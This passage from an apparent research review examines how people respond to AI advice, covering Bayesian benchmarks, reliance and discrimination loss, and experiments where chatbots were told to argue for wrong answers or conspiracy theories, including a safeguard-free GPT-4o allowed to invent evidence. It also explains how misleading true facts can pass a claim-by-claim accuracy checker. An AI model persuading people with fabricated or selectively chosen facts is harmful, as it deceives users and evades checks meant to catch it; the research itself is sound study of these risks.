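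The surest people did not necessarily move too far. Bayes' rule treats a stated 98% as accurate, but these participants' initial judgments were on the right side of 50% less than two thirds of the time. Someone who is often wrong when they say 98% may do better by moving a long way when a tool contradicts them. Kovach and colleagues calculated how much people would have gained by moving from their initial judgment to the Bayesian one, and the gain was largest where the tool contradicted an extreme judgment. A benchmark built on people's stated beliefs reflects their overconfidence. The ideal reasoner in the radiology study avoids this problem because its estimates come from how often radiologists' judgments matched the specialists' verdict.

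### When people don't know how reliable the tool is

The calculations so far assume that the person knows the tool's accuracy, but users of real AI systems rarely do. If the tool is right 80% of the time, the viewer who went from 70% to 54% gave its answer half the proper weight. But if the viewer believed the tool was right only two thirds of the time, their likelihood ratio was 0.5, and Bayes' rule gives 54%. The move to 54% could therefore be an error of reasoning or correct reasoning from a mistaken belief about the tool's accuracy.

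Kovach and colleagues conclude that there is no single correct update in this situation. If researchers place no limits on what a person might believe about the tool, Bayes' rule can justify any movement from any starting point other than 0% or 100%. It could even justify going from 70% to 90% after the answer "under 21" if the person thought the tool usually got faces like this one wrong.

Telling people the tool's accuracy narrows the range of reasonable moves. Kovach and colleagues gave 188 participants the tool's overall accuracy in the instructions, and its success rates for people over and under 21 with every message. These participants still couldn't calculate exactly how far to move, because they knew how accurate the tool was across all faces, but not on faces that looked to them like the one on the screen. To calculate a benchmark, researchers also have to assume that the tool's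 mistakes are unrelated to the person's. The informed participants moved much like the 189 who received no information about the tool.

After the experiment, the two groups also had similar opinions of the tool's accuracy. On average, the informed group thought it had been right 68% of the time and the other group 67%, when the true figure was 76%. Someone reasoning correctly from a 68% success rate for both kinds of face would give the messages between about half and three quarters of their proper weight. Underestimating the tool's accuracy could therefore explain a good part of the underweighting, and people who thought the tool was more accurate did give its messages more weight. But underestimating its accuracy doesn't explain why movement was largest at the extremes.

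Agarwal and colleagues likewise take no position on whether their radiologists broke Bayes' rule or applied it to mistaken beliefs about the program. Researchers can still compare how far people moved with how far the program's true record justified moving. This shows how much accuracy people missed by not knowing that record or not using it, which matters to a hospital even if nobody reasoned badly.

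People can also learn a tool's reliability from experience, and Bayes' rule gives a benchmark for that too. Suppose someone thinks a tool is right 70% of the time, and is as confident as if they had seen it get 7 out of 10 answers right. If they then see it get 10 out of 10 right, they should combine the two records, which gives 17 out of 20, or 85%. Someone with a stronger starting belief, as if they had seen it get 70 out of 100 right, should move only to about 73%.

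Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human–AI Interaction*, used this kind of benchmark with 240 people who worked with one simulated AI on grammar checking, travel planning and questions about images. The researchers wrote the AI's outputs in advance to fix its accuracy on each task. Participants' beliefs about its accuracy moved in the right direction, but at about half the Bayesian rate. They also carried part of those beliefs into the next task, so a person who finished one task rating the AI 10 points higher than someone else started the next rating it 3 to 4 points higher.

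Biswas and colleagues expected rational users to start afresh with each task. That seems too strict, since a system that is good at grammar might reasonably be a little more likely to be good at travel planning, and participants had no other information to start from. Participants also learned slowly, which is more clearly a shortfall and means that someone can underweight a good tool long after its record is clear.

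### From beliefs to scores

In many experiments, the researcher records only which answer a person chose and wants to know how much responding poorly to advice lowered that person's score. Guo and colleagues define two reference points for measuring this loss. The rational baseline is the expected score from the better of two fixed policies, always following the tool or always keeping one's own answer. The rational benchmark is the expected score of an ideal reasoner who chooses between the two answers case by case, using everything visible in the case and knowing how accurate the person and the tool tend to be in such cases.

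In the earlier example, a person is right on 70 questions out of 100 and a tool is right on 80. They disagree on 38, and the tool is right on 24 of those. Suppose the questions are photographs of faces. Of the 38 they disagree on, 20 are sharp and 18 are blurred. The tool is right on 18 of the sharp ones but only 6 of the blurred ones. An ideal reasoner follows the tool on the sharp photographs and keeps the person's answer on the blurred ones.

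| Who decides | Disagreements in which they follow the tool | Faces judged correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Someone who always copies the tool (the baseline) | All 38 | 80 |
| An ideal reasoner (the benchmark) | 20 sharp photographs | 86 |
| A wary person | 10 sharp photographs | 78 |
| An undiscerning person | 13 sharp photographs and 7 blurred ones | 78 |

A person can fairly be expected to score at most 86. Someone who always knew which answer was right would score 94, but the photographs don't contain enough information to always know.

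The wary person and the undiscerning person have the same score for different reasons. To separate these reasons, Guo and colleagues calculate the best score possible for someone who follows the tool as often as the real person did. For the wary person, who follows the tool only 10 times, that is 78, the score they actually got. They lose all 8 of their points by following the tool too rarely, which Guo and colleagues call reliance loss. The undiscerning person follows the tool as often as the ideal reasoner does, so their best possible score is 86. They lose 8 points by following it in the wrong cases, which is discrimination loss.

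These losses roughly correspond to a badly placed threshold (c) and a weak ability to tell good advice from bad (d′), but they are in units of the score, so a researcher can see which problem is worth fixing. Guo and colleagues divide each loss by the gap between baseline and benchmark, here 6 points. Both people in the example lose 133% of that gap. A total above 100% means the person would have done better with a blanket policy.

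Guo and colleagues applied the framework to an experiment that Bansal and colleagues published in 2021, in which people answered LSAT questions with an AI that was about as accurate as they were. Participants saw the AI's recommendation alone or with one of three kinds of explanation. People and the AI together scored higher than either would have alone, but the explanations made no significant difference. Explanations seemed to help when the AI was right and hurt when it was wrong, so Bansal and colleagues suspected that the explanations had made people rely on the AI too much.

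The reanalysis found that people followed the AI more often than the ideal reasoner would have, which is how Guo and colleagues define over-reliance, but that this lowered their performance very little. Nearly all of the loss was discrimination loss, which was so large that people achieved only a small part of the possible gain over the baseline. Getting people to trust the AI less overall would therefore have barely improved their performance. To improve it substantially, explanations would have to help people see which of the AI's answers were likely to be right.

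The size of the discrimination loss depends on how much the ideal reasoner can know. Guo and colleagues worked out the ideal choices from the same answers they used to score them. When few observations share the same details, this nearly lets the ideal reasoner see which answer was right, which is like raising the ceiling in the example from 86 to 94. They describe the result as an upper bound. As a check, they grouped similar cases so that the reasoner could learn only general patterns, and discrimination loss was still the main problem. However, the ideal reasoner knows the AI's record on each type of question, which the participants had to guess.

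The framework can also show that an experiment had little chance of finding that people and AI do better together than either would alone. In a 2019 study by Lai and Tan, people used an AI to spot fake hotel reviews. The AI was so much more accurate than they were that the benchmark was barely above the baseline, and copying the AI was almost the best anyone could do. Low scores were therefore a sign that people should have followed the AI more, and the study could reveal very little about whether they knew when not to follow it.

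The framework covers only choices between the person's answer and the tool's. Someone who moves an estimate from 40 to 55 after seeing the tool's answer of 60 has adopted neither, and Guo and colleagues leave such cases to future work.

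## Experiments that decide when the tool is right or wrong

The benchmarks in the last section depend on estimates of how accurate the person and the tool tend to be. Experimenters can avoid much of that estimation by controlling when the tool is right. For each question, they randomly assign each participant correct or incorrect advice, then compare how often people follow each kind.

Experiments draw at random whether the advice is correct because a tool otherwise makes most of its mistakes on hard questions, where people struggle too. If people follow a tool less often on blurred photographs, they may have noticed that its advice there is bad, or they may just treat blurred photographs differently. With a random draw, every question comes with correct advice for some people and incorrect advice for others, so the questions themselves can't explain a difference in how often people follow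 each kind. The draw also produces plenty of errors to study, which an accurate tool would rarely make.

If people follow correct and incorrect advice equally often, they are moving toward the tool's answer regardless of the truth. If they follow correct advice more often, they are responding to the truth, but perhaps only through what they already knew. Someone who gets 80% of two-option questions right and never looks at the advice will match correct advice 80% of the time and incorrect advice 20% of the time, a gap of 60 points. Someone who copies every answer has no gap. Researchers therefore need either an initial judgment from each person, so that they can count only the cases where the advice disagrees with it, or a separate group that answers without advice. They also need questions with known answers, although on disputed beliefs they can randomise which side an AI argues.

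### A quiz partner that argues for either answer

*When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) compared people who received advice with a separate group who worked alone. The study recruited 1,242 people in the United States in February 2025, and 888 of them took a quiz of ten two-choice questions, with a chance of a £10 bonus for a high score. Of the quiz takers, 180 worked alone, 354 discussed each question in a live chat with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model from Anthropic, and 354 did so with one of the remaining participants, who could earn a bonus for persuading them. Before each chat, the persuader was randomly assigned an answer to argue for. The quiz takers knew only that their partner's input might or might not be helpful.

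Quiz takers chose Claude's answer 88.6% of the time when it was correct and 45.7% of the time when it was incorrect. For human persuaders, the figures were 85.1% and 35.4%.

Many of these people would have given the same answer without the chat. Those working alone got 70.2% of questions right, so about 70% of the others would probably have agreed with correct advice, and about 30% with incorrect advice, before reading it. By that estimate, Claude raised agreement by roughly 18 points when it argued for the correct answer and 16 when it argued for the incorrect one.

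This is only approximate, because a third of the questions in the pool asked for predictions, such as whether New York would be warmer two weeks later. Nobody knew those answers during the quiz, so for these questions Liu and colleagues counted advice as correct if it matched the recent trend. The trend held for 14 of the 18 predictions. Without them, the comparison is cleaner:

| | Claude argued for the correct answer | Claude argued for the incorrect answer |
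|---|---|---|
| Chose Claude's answer | 94% | 40% |
| Would probably have chosen it alone | About 80% | About 20% |
| Difference made by the chat | About 14 points | About 20 points |
| Share of likely disagreements that Claude won | About 70% | About 25% |

The hit rate and false-alarm rate estimated in the last row give a d′ of about 1.2, far above the 0.43 from Berger and colleagues' pooled data. But many of the quiz questions were easy. One asked whether the first person on the moon was Neil Armstrong or Lassie Armstrong, and people working alone got 12 of the 54 questions right more than 90% of the time. Quiz takers were much harder to shift when they knew the answer than when they were guessing. The high d′ may therefore reflect how much people knew rather than how well they could spot a bad argument.

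Over all ten questions, including the predictions, quiz takers got 82.4% right when Claude argued for the correct answer and 55.1% when it argued for the incorrect one. The average of the two is about 69%, almost the same as the score of people working alone. The chats lasted at least two minutes, while people working alone could move on after 20 seconds, so extra thinking time may explain some of the difference between the groups.

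### A chatbot with planted errors

In three experiments in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026), people chose whether to consult a chatbot, whereas Liu and colleagues' quiz takers couldn't avoid the chat. The questions were seven puzzles from the Cognitive Reflection Test, each with a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

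In the first experiment, held in a university laboratory, 121 people worked on puzzles alone and 238 could open a chatbot running on OpenAI's GPT-4o. For each puzzle, hidden instructions made the chatbot give either the correct answer or the tempting wrong one, with a short explanation. Those with access opened it on just over half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed correct advice 92.7% of the time and wrong advice 79.8% of the time.

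Those two figures can be compared fairly because nobody could know which kind of advice they would get before opening the chatbot. But both are agreement rates, and the wrong advice was the same mistake that many people make unaided. Someone who would have answered "10 cents" alone therefore counts as having followed the chatbot.

The group without a chatbot, which got 45.8% of the puzzles right, helps correct for this. People with access to the chatbot got 71.0% right when its advice was correct and 31.5% when it was wrong, including puzzles on which they never opened it. These figures imply that people got about 45% right when they left the chatbot closed, about the same as the group without one. So those who opened it would probably have got about 46% right alone. Correct advice raised that to 92.7%, so it fixed about 86% of the answers that would otherwise have been wrong. Wrong advice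 led people to get wrong nearly 60% of the puzzles they would otherwise have got right.

The correction narrows the gap between following correct and incorrect advice in the quiz and widens it in the puzzles. In the quiz, people's own knowledge had increased the gap from about 45 points to 54. In the puzzles, the tempting wrong answers had reduced it from about 27 points to 13. Judged by the raw percentages, Shaw and Nave's participants seem almost unable to tell good advice from bad, but the corrected percentages give a d′ of about 0.85. Their bigger problem was a low threshold for following advice. Their response bias, c, was about −0.65, close in size to the bias in Berger and colleagues' data but in the opposite direction, since Berger's participants were reluctant to follow advice.

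Shaw and Nave call the uncritical adoption of an AI's answer "cognitive surrender". Across their pooled experiments, they counted surrender in 73.2% of the cases where people consulted the chatbot and it gave a wrong answer. They counted everyone who ended with the chatbot's wrong answer, including people who would have made the same mistake alone, so the true rate must be lower.

In the third experiment, with 450 people online, some participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer and learned after every puzzle whether they had been right. They rejected wrong advice 42.3% of the time, compared with 20.0% in the control group, and followed correct advice slightly more often (92.2% against 87.6%). Most of the interventions described earlier made people either warier or more trusting, but this one improved their responses to both kinds of advice. Part of the reason is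 that these participants were better at the puzzles. On one puzzle that everyone answered without the chatbot, 64.2% were right, compared with 42.4% of the control group. Because the same people received both the money and the feedback, the experiment can't separate their effects.

### Knowing the answer and judging the argument

To find out whether people's responses depend on the advice being correct, researchers need to know what each person believed before receiving it. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, asked students 30 two-option questions about science, logic and probability, and had them rate their confidence in each answer. Each student then discussed five of the questions with an AI adviser and answered them again. The adviser ran on GPT-4.5, a 2025 OpenAI model, and the researchers had told it which answer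 to argue for.

The first four questions were ones the student had been most sure about, two answered correctly and two incorrectly. The fifth was one the student had been least sure about. On that question, the adviser always disagreed with the student's answer, which was right or wrong at random.

In the first conversation, students who disagreed with the adviser switched 84% of the time when it was right and 57% when it was wrong, in the first two experiments combined. They gave up wrong answers more readily than right ones, even though they had been about 90% sure of these answers on average. The difference vanished on the fifth question, where students in the first experiment switched 76% of the time when the adviser was right and 82% when it was wrong, so there is no evidence that they could tell right advice from wrong.

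Students apparently needed some knowledge of a question to recognise a bad argument about it. The argument also seems to matter, because correct advice had no advantage over incorrect advice in a later experiment that replaced the conversation with a single line naming an answer.

Jones and colleagues also varied the adviser's record. On the first four questions it was always right, right half the time or always wrong. The table shows how often it then persuaded students on the fifth:

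| Adviser's record on the first four questions | Students told the correct answer each time | Students told nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Always right | 95% | 90% |
| Right half the time | 80% | 88% |
| Always wrong | 61% | 89% |

Without feedback, four wrong arguments in a row made no difference. The two columns come from experiments run at different times, but a third experiment, which assigned feedback at random, found the same pattern. In that experiment, students had answered the last question correctly with 95% confidence. With feedback, the adviser talked 67% of them out of the right answer if its earlier answers had all been right, and 21% if they had all been wrong. Without feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, a difference that could be due to chance.

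Liu and colleagues' quiz takers did learn something without feedback. Their acceptance of Claude's incorrect answers fell by about 1.6 points with each question. After holding firmly to a correct answer that Claude argued against, they went along with Claude 60.5% of the time, down from 72.6% before. The two studies' results probably differ because the quiz takers often knew the answers and could tell when Claude was wrong. Jones and colleagues' students were wrong on half of the questions they felt surest about, so their own knowledge was a poor check on the adviser.

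### Advice that is always wrong

*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* reports five experiments in which nearly all the advice was wrong. In total, 3,132 people answered six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated film *Momo*. The researchers picked details too minor to appear in much online text, so that a language model would be likely to invent an answer. Step 3.5 Flash, a model from StepFun, got the questions wrong almost every time.

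Neither Liu and colleagues nor Jones and colleagues let people decline to answer, but here participants could write "I don't know". Without AI, and with no money at stake, they did so on between 17% and 44% of questions, depending on the experiment. With AI the range was 1% to 6%. In the last experiment, the advice appeared automatically beside each question. Some participants there also earned 10 cents for each correct answer and lost 10 cents for each incorrect one, while "I don't know" cost nothing:

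| Group in the last experiment | Correct | Incorrect | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI, no money at stake | 27% | 38% | 35% |
| AI, no money at stake | 7% | 92% | 1% |
| No AI, money at stake | 27% | 34% | 39% |
| AI, money at stake | 14% | 79% | 7% |

(The incorrect answers are what remains after subtracting the other two columns.)

Across the experiments, AI advice cut the share of correct answers from 27.5% to 9.2% among people with no money at stake. These people must have dropped about two thirds of the correct answers they would have given and used the AI's answers instead. If they had turned to the AI only when they would otherwise have written "I don't know", the share of correct answers could not have fallen.

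At these stakes, people can expect to gain money by answering only if they are more than 50% sure. The percentages in the table imply that people with money at stake lost an average of about 4 cents over the six questions without AI and about 39 cents with it, whereas they would have lost nothing by writing "I don't know" six times.

The researchers argue that participants can't have been sensibly delegating to a reliable tool, since the tool was unreliable. But participants had no way of knowing that, and someone who had found chatbots good at film trivia could reasonably expect this one to be good at it too. The experiments show that people in this situation accept wrong answers instead of admitting they don't know. They can't show whether people would have followed correct advice more readily, because the tool gave almost none.

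The measure of "I don't know" also has a weakness, because it includes blank answers and random typing along with explicit admissions of ignorance. Some of these responses may have come from bored participants, who could easily copy an AI answer when one was on the screen. Boredom is unlikely to be the whole explanation, though, since putting money at stake should have reduced it, but the "I don't know" rate without AI rose slightly.

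### Confidence after advice

People generally felt surer after using AI, whether or not it had helped them. Liu and colleagues' quiz takers averaged 78.9% confidence with Claude and 66.5% without it, although they were about equally accurate either way. In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, confidence was 77.0% with access to the chatbot and 65.3% without. In their third experiment, people who consulted a chatbot that gave wrong answers were as confident as those whose chatbot gave correct ones.

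The gap was widest with the film questions. In the one experiment that measured confidence, people without AI and with no money at stake rated their confidence at 29.6 out of 100 on average, close to the 28% of questions they got right. With AI, they rated it at 75.9 and got 10% right. Money at stake changed these ratings only a little, to 37.7 without AI and 73.5 with it.

*Study links conflicting AI advice to lower confidence in decisions* (Salvador, 2026), a business-news report, describes a study published in the journal *Decision Support Systems* in August 2026. Leily Soleimanof and Derrick Neufeld of Ivey Business School had 440 people play a money-sharing game. After a short conversation with another player, each participant predicted how much that player had given them and rated their confidence. They then saw an estimate labelled as AI, which the researchers had set above or below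 the prediction, and answered again. Confidence fell, and it fell further among people who rejected the estimate.

Differences in the designs could explain this. The film and puzzle experiments compared people who had AI with people who didn't, on questions where many had little idea of the answer. Soleimanof and Neufeld compared the same people before and after a disagreement, on a question about someone they had just talked to. The estimate those people saw also came without reasons that might have reassured them.

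Jones and colleagues' results suggest that a person's initial confidence matters too. On the question students had been least sure about, their average confidence rose from 21% to 76% after the adviser disagreed with them. On the question they had been 95% sure about in the third experiment, it fell to 81%. Regression to the mean would cause some movement of this kind even without advice. A 55-point rise is too large for that to be the main cause, but the smaller falls are harder to interpret. Soleimanof and Neufeld had no group that answered twice without advice, so some of the fall in their study may come from asking people to reconsider.

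### Are the planted errors too common?

These experiments make the tool wrong on half the questions or on nearly all of them, and few people would keep using a tool that bad. The accuracy figures show how much this matters. If a tool is right on a share r of questions, and people respond to its right and wrong answers as they did in the experiments, then

accuracy with the tool = r × accuracy after correct advice + (1 − r) × accuracy after incorrect advice

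| Share of questions the tool gets right | Liu and colleagues' quiz (70% alone) | Shaw and Nave's puzzles (46% alone) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 69% | 51% |
| 80% | 77% | 63% |
| 95% | 81% | 69% |

People would gain from the quiz partner if it was right more than about 55% of the time, and from the chatbot if it was right more than about 36% of the time. The harm from wrong advice in these experiments is real, but it is therefore weak evidence that using a good tool is a mistake.

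The formula assumes that people would treat a good tool's errors as they treated a bad tool's, which is probably too optimistic. Among students who received feedback in Jones and colleagues' experiment, those whose adviser had been right on all of the first four questions ended up with its answer in 96% of the disagreements in which it was wrong. The figure was 71% when the adviser had been right on two of the four. Each figure comes from fewer than 25 students, but the direction makes sense, because people who trust a tool for its good record are more likely to follow its next mistake. At those rates, a tool that was wrong in 50 of 100 disagreements would mislead people about 36 times, and one that was wrong in 5 would mislead them about 5 times. The better tool would do less harm in total, although each of its errors would be more likely to mislead someone.

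How the errors were produced also matters. Claude and GPT-4.5 were told to argue for wrong answers as persuasively as possible, and GPT-4o was told to give the mistake that people find most tempting. An unprompted mistake might be easier to notice. The wrong film answers are closer to ordinary use because the model made them up on its own, but newer models make fewer such errors. In July 2026 the researchers asked GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 the same film questions, and the models were often right on five of the six. All three failed on the last, which asked what vehicle a character named Monica drives in an Italian comedy. One answered a scooter, one said she has no car, and one named the wrong model of Toyota, so the remaining errors were still specific and plausible.

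The main result held with a different model. Liu and colleagues repeated their quiz with 559 new people, using DeepSeek v3 instead of Claude and questions about personal finance and conspiracy theories instead of predictions. People answered 75.3% of questions correctly alone, 83.6% when the AI argued for the correct answer and 57.8% when it argued for the incorrect one. But none of these experiments used a leading 2026 model as the adviser. Such a model might defend a wrong answer more convincingly, and people who use AI every day may respond to it differently than participants did in early 2025.

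The finding that most needs testing with better advice is that people almost stopped answering "I don't know." The researchers acknowledge they don't know whether this would happen as much with a tool that was usually right. If it did, it would often be an improvement, because people would replace "I don't know" with correct answers. They would do worse on the few questions where the tool was wrong and they would otherwise have said they didn't know.

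## Experiments that vary the evidence the tool gives

Experiments that randomly assign the tool a right or wrong answer show how often people end up with the right one, but not what persuaded them. Two people may accept the same correct answer from a chatbot, one because its reasons are good and the other because it writes well. A chatbot arguing for a wrong answer may also make only true statements. Experimenters have to vary the evidence itself to find out whether good evidence moves people further than bad evidence.

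The simplest way to vary the evidence is to remove it. In their third experiment, Jones and colleagues let some students discuss each question with the AI adviser and showed others a single line naming the adviser's answer. On the last question, the adviser always opposed a correct answer, and 42% of students who had the discussion abandoned that answer, compared with 17% of those who saw only the line. Giving reasons made a wrong answer much more persuasive.

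On the first four questions, reasons helped correct answers more than incorrect ones. These are the figures for students who disagreed with the adviser and never learned the right answers along the way:

| Form of the advice | Switched to a correct answer | Switched to an incorrect answer |
|---|---|---|
| One line naming the answer | 25% | 32% |
| Conversation | 81% | 48% |

The conversations raised acceptance of correct answers by 56 percentage points and of incorrect answers by 16, which suggests that students responded partly to the quality of the reasons. But in the first conversation, acceptance was 65% for correct answers and 59% for incorrect ones, a gap that could be due to chance. The gap widened only later, after one group had been listening to an adviser that was always right and the other to one that was always wrong, so students' impressions of the adviser may also have mattered.

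In a fourth experiment, other participants took the AI's place in some of the conversations. On the last question, human advisers won 65% of disagreements when they were right and 33% when they were wrong. GPT-5, a 2025 model from OpenAI, won 78% when it was right and 63% when it was wrong. Its advantage over people was therefore 13 points when arguing for a correct answer and 30 points when arguing for an incorrect one. The difference between those advantages could be due to chance, but it is what one would expect if a fluent model can make weak evidence look strong.

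### One theory, argued for or against

Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies*, asked 2,724 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. Many chose the assassination of John F. Kennedy or the origins of COVID-19. Participants rated their confidence that the theory was true from 0 to 100, and the researchers kept only people who answered between 25 and 75. They randomly assigned each person to a conversation with GPT-4o, which argued either for or against the theory. Participants could send up to ten messages before rating the theory again.

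The first of three experiments used a version of GPT-4o without its usual safeguards, and the instructions allowed it to make up evidence. Belief rose by 13.7 points on average when the AI argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 points when it argued against. In the second experiment, which used the standard GPT-4o with the same instructions, belief rose by 11.9 points and fell by 12.9. In both experiments, the difference between the rise and the fall could be due to chance.

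In the first experiment, arguments against a theory moved 16% of people by 40 points or more, while arguments for a theory moved only 8% that far, a difference the averages don't show. Arguments for a theory more often produced small shifts, as if they had persuaded people that it might have some truth to it.

Participants' opinions of the evidence were a poor guide to its quality. In the first experiment, they rated the AI's arguments 4.1 out of 5 when it argued for the theory they had picked and 3.8 when it argued against it. When it argued for the theory, they also reported learning more that was new to them, and their trust in AI rose more. Since everyone had picked a theory they half believed, arguments in its favour may have been more pleasant to read.

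### Checking claims one at a time

To find out how good the evidence was, Costello and colleagues used other AI models to check it:

1. GPT-4 went through the AI's messages and listed the factual claims in each.
2. Sonar Pro, a model from the company Perplexity that searches the web, looked up each claim separately and scored it from 0 (completely false) to 100 (completely true).
3. The researchers averaged the scores within each conversation.

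The researchers checked 95,705 claims this way. For the third experiment, they told the standard GPT-4o to use only accurate and truthful arguments, whichever side it argued for.

| Version of GPT-4o | Accuracy of claims for the theory | Rise in belief | Accuracy of claims against the theory | Fall in belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without its usual safeguards | 70 | 13.7 | 79 | 12.1 |
| Standard | 77 | 11.9 | 89 | 12.9 |
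| Standard, told to use only accurate claims | 90 | 4.8 | 91 | 11.2 |

In the first two rows, the claims for the theories were clearly less accurate than the claims against them but moved people about as far. So people in these conversations gave little weight to accuracy, perhaps because they had no way to judge it.

The last row seems more encouraging. Telling the AI to be accurate cut the rise in belief by more than half and left the fall almost unchanged. But some of that cut came from a change in what the AI argued, and not from participants being harder to fool. In about 15% of the conversations in which GPT-4o was supposed to argue for a theory, it didn't really do so, and it often ended up arguing against the theory as it presented accurate facts. Belief fell by 14.4 points in those conversations. The figures imply that belief rose by about 8 points in the others, so the AI's failure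 to argue its side explains nearly half of the drop from 11.9 to 4.8. (The paper describes the reduction in the remaining conversations as 67%, but 8 is 67% of 11.9, so this seems to be the share that was left.)

Costello and colleagues also compared arguments for and against using only conversations about theories that the model would argue both ways. The arguments against moved people 3.2 points further than the arguments for, with an uncertainty range from about 0.2 to 6.1. When the claims on both sides were equally accurate, arguing for the truth was therefore more persuasive, but probably not by much.

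### True facts that mislead

An AI can raise belief in a dubious theory without saying anything false, by choosing which facts to mention. Psychologists call this paltering. In the hydropower example, suppose the true share is 42% because the year was unusually dry, and a chatbot is instructed to argue for 60%. It could describe every large dam in the country, give the correct capacity of each, and add that hydropower did supply 60% in an earlier, wetter year. Every claim would score close to 100, because the checker rates one claim at a time and no step in the procedure would detect that the chatbot left out the drought.

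Costello and colleagues found signs of this in all three experiments. Even in the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims, arguments for the theories raised belief by 13.4, 9.7 and 8.2 points. The 13.4-point rise, from the first experiment, was almost the same as that experiment's average for all conversations.

Averaging the scores is also a problem because it treats every claim as equally important. A message with nine harmless background facts and one decisive false claim can score 90 out of 100. So a low score is good evidence that an argument was bad, but a high score is only weak evidence that it was good. To catch misleading arguments, researchers would also need to assess how much each claim supports the conclusion and whether the AI left out facts that would have changed a reader's mind.

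### What the conspiracy experiments lack

None of the three experiments had a control group that talked to the AI about something unrelated. Random assignment makes the gap between the two sides trustworthy, but without a control group the experiments can't show how much each side contributed to it. Suppose that ten minutes of thinking about a conspiracy theory lowers belief in it by 3 points, whatever the AI says. In the first experiment, the arguments for the theories would then have raised belief by 16.7 points, and the arguments against would have lowered it by 9.1. The gap would still be 25.8 points, but the two sides would no longer look equally powerful.

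*Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* included the missing comparison. Its 789 participants held conspiratorial views about the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump in July 2024. Some talked to an AI meant to reduce their belief, and the rest either talked to an AI about an irrelevant topic or read a fact sheet about the event. Belief was 0.38 standard deviations lower afterward in the first group than in the others. So second thoughts alone can't explain why AI conversations reduce conspiracy beliefs. But the experiment tested only arguments against the theories, so it doesn't show how much of the rise in belief was real.

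The instruction to be accurate also wasn't randomly assigned. Costello and colleagues recruited different people for each experiment, and the groups' average ages ranged from 47 to 59, so differences between the experiments could partly reflect who took part. The instruction may have changed the AI's tone and confidence as well as its facts. A cleaner method is to vary one feature at a time within a single experiment. *Just the facts* did this for GPT-4's arguments against conspiracy theories, testing eight versions of the conversation with 1,297 people. The conversations still reduced belief after most of the changes.

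It is also hard to say how long the effects last. After the conversations in favour of a theory, the researchers told participants that the AI had misled them, and a second conversation corrected its false claims. In the first experiment, belief then fell by 17.7 points, to 5.8 points below where it had started. That could mean good evidence persuaded people more than bad evidence, but participants had also just read that the AI had deceived them, which gave them a reason to discount its arguments without weighing the corrections. The researchers were right to correct people straight away, but as a result nobody knows how long the false beliefs would have lasted. Science Media Centre's *Using chatbots to reduce conspiracy beliefs* describes an earlier experiment with 2,190 believers in which belief fell by 20% on average and stayed down for at least two months. Fact-checkers found 99% of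 a sample of the AI's arguments in that experiment to be true.

### Hearing both sides

One remedy for selective evidence is to have a second AI argue the opposite case. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) tested this with 68 people who judged whether claims about COVID-19 were true. Half held mainstream views about the pandemic and half were sceptical of those views. The claims were specific (for example, that homemade cloth masks block fewer bacteria and viruses than surgical ones), and each had an answer based on journal articles.

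Judges gave an initial judgment and a confidence rating, went through three rounds of discussion, and then gave a final judgment. In a debate, two copies of GPT-4o argued for "true" and "false", and judges could question both. In the other format, one copy argued for one answer, which was right about half the time. All the AI advisers cited reference sources.

A judge can't copy the AI in a debate, because the AI gives both answers. Any improvement has to come from the arguments or from the judge reconsidering the question. The last two columns of the table follow from the reported accuracy and the share of judges who changed their answers.

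| Judges' starting beliefs | Format | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers abandoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | Debate | 64% | 71% | 43% | 13% |
| Mainstream | One adviser | 63% | 56% | 42% | 36% |
| Sceptical | Debate | 62% | 69% | 46% | 17% |
| Sceptical | One adviser | 59% | 64% | 49% | 25% |

Debates improved accuracy by about 7 points for both mainstream and sceptical judges. The paper's most prominent figures, gains of 15.2 points for mainstream judges and 4.7 for sceptical ones, are the differences in final accuracy between debate and a single adviser. About half of the 15.2 points comes from the single adviser making mainstream judges less accurate, and the 4.7 points could be due to chance.

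With debates, judges abandoned far fewer right answers, presumably because someone was there to defend those answers, but they did not correct more of their mistakes. Misleading arguments seem to do less damage when the reader also sees the facts they leave out.

The comparison depends heavily on how often the single adviser was wrong. Judges were right 84% of the time after hearing a correct adviser, 37% after an incorrect one, and 70% after seeing both sides. If those rates held, a single adviser that was right more than about 70% of the time would leave judges more accurate than a debate would. Debate is therefore most useful when the AI is unreliable or when nobody knows how reliable it is. Rahman and colleagues also had no group that judged the claims twice without AI, so some of the 7-point gain may come from reconsidering.

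### Evidence people can check for themselves

Experiments can also test whether people use evidence by letting them choose whether to read it. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) gave 208 people eight claims from fact-checking websites. An AI system built on Qwen2.5, a mid-sized 2024 model, judged each claim true or false and gave its certainty as a percentage. Participants could click to read the two documents the verdict was based on. Some also saw a written explanation of the verdict or of the AI's uncertainty. They then decided whether to use the AI's verdict or do more research.

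Participants used the AI's verdict 73% of the time when it was correct and 36% of the time when it was wrong. That gap is bigger than in many of the experiments described earlier, but the documents may not have caused it, since there was no comparison group without them. The AI was also wrong about the same four claims for everyone, and those claims may have been easier to doubt. Participants didn't give an initial judgment, so it's unclear whether some already knew the answers.

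Only three people never opened a document, and 64% opened both documents for every claim. In earlier studies, when an AI provided links to outside websites, between 10% and 28% of people clicked on them. Warren and colleagues suggest that more people opened the documents in their study because the documents were on the same screen, although the task was also explicitly about checking.

Among people who saw only a verdict and a percentage, 83% opened all the documents, compared with 55% and 57% of those who saw the two kinds of written explanation. The explanations were randomly assigned, so they probably made people less likely to read the evidence. People who saw explanations didn't follow the AI's wrong verdicts significantly more often, perhaps because the explanations quoted the documents.

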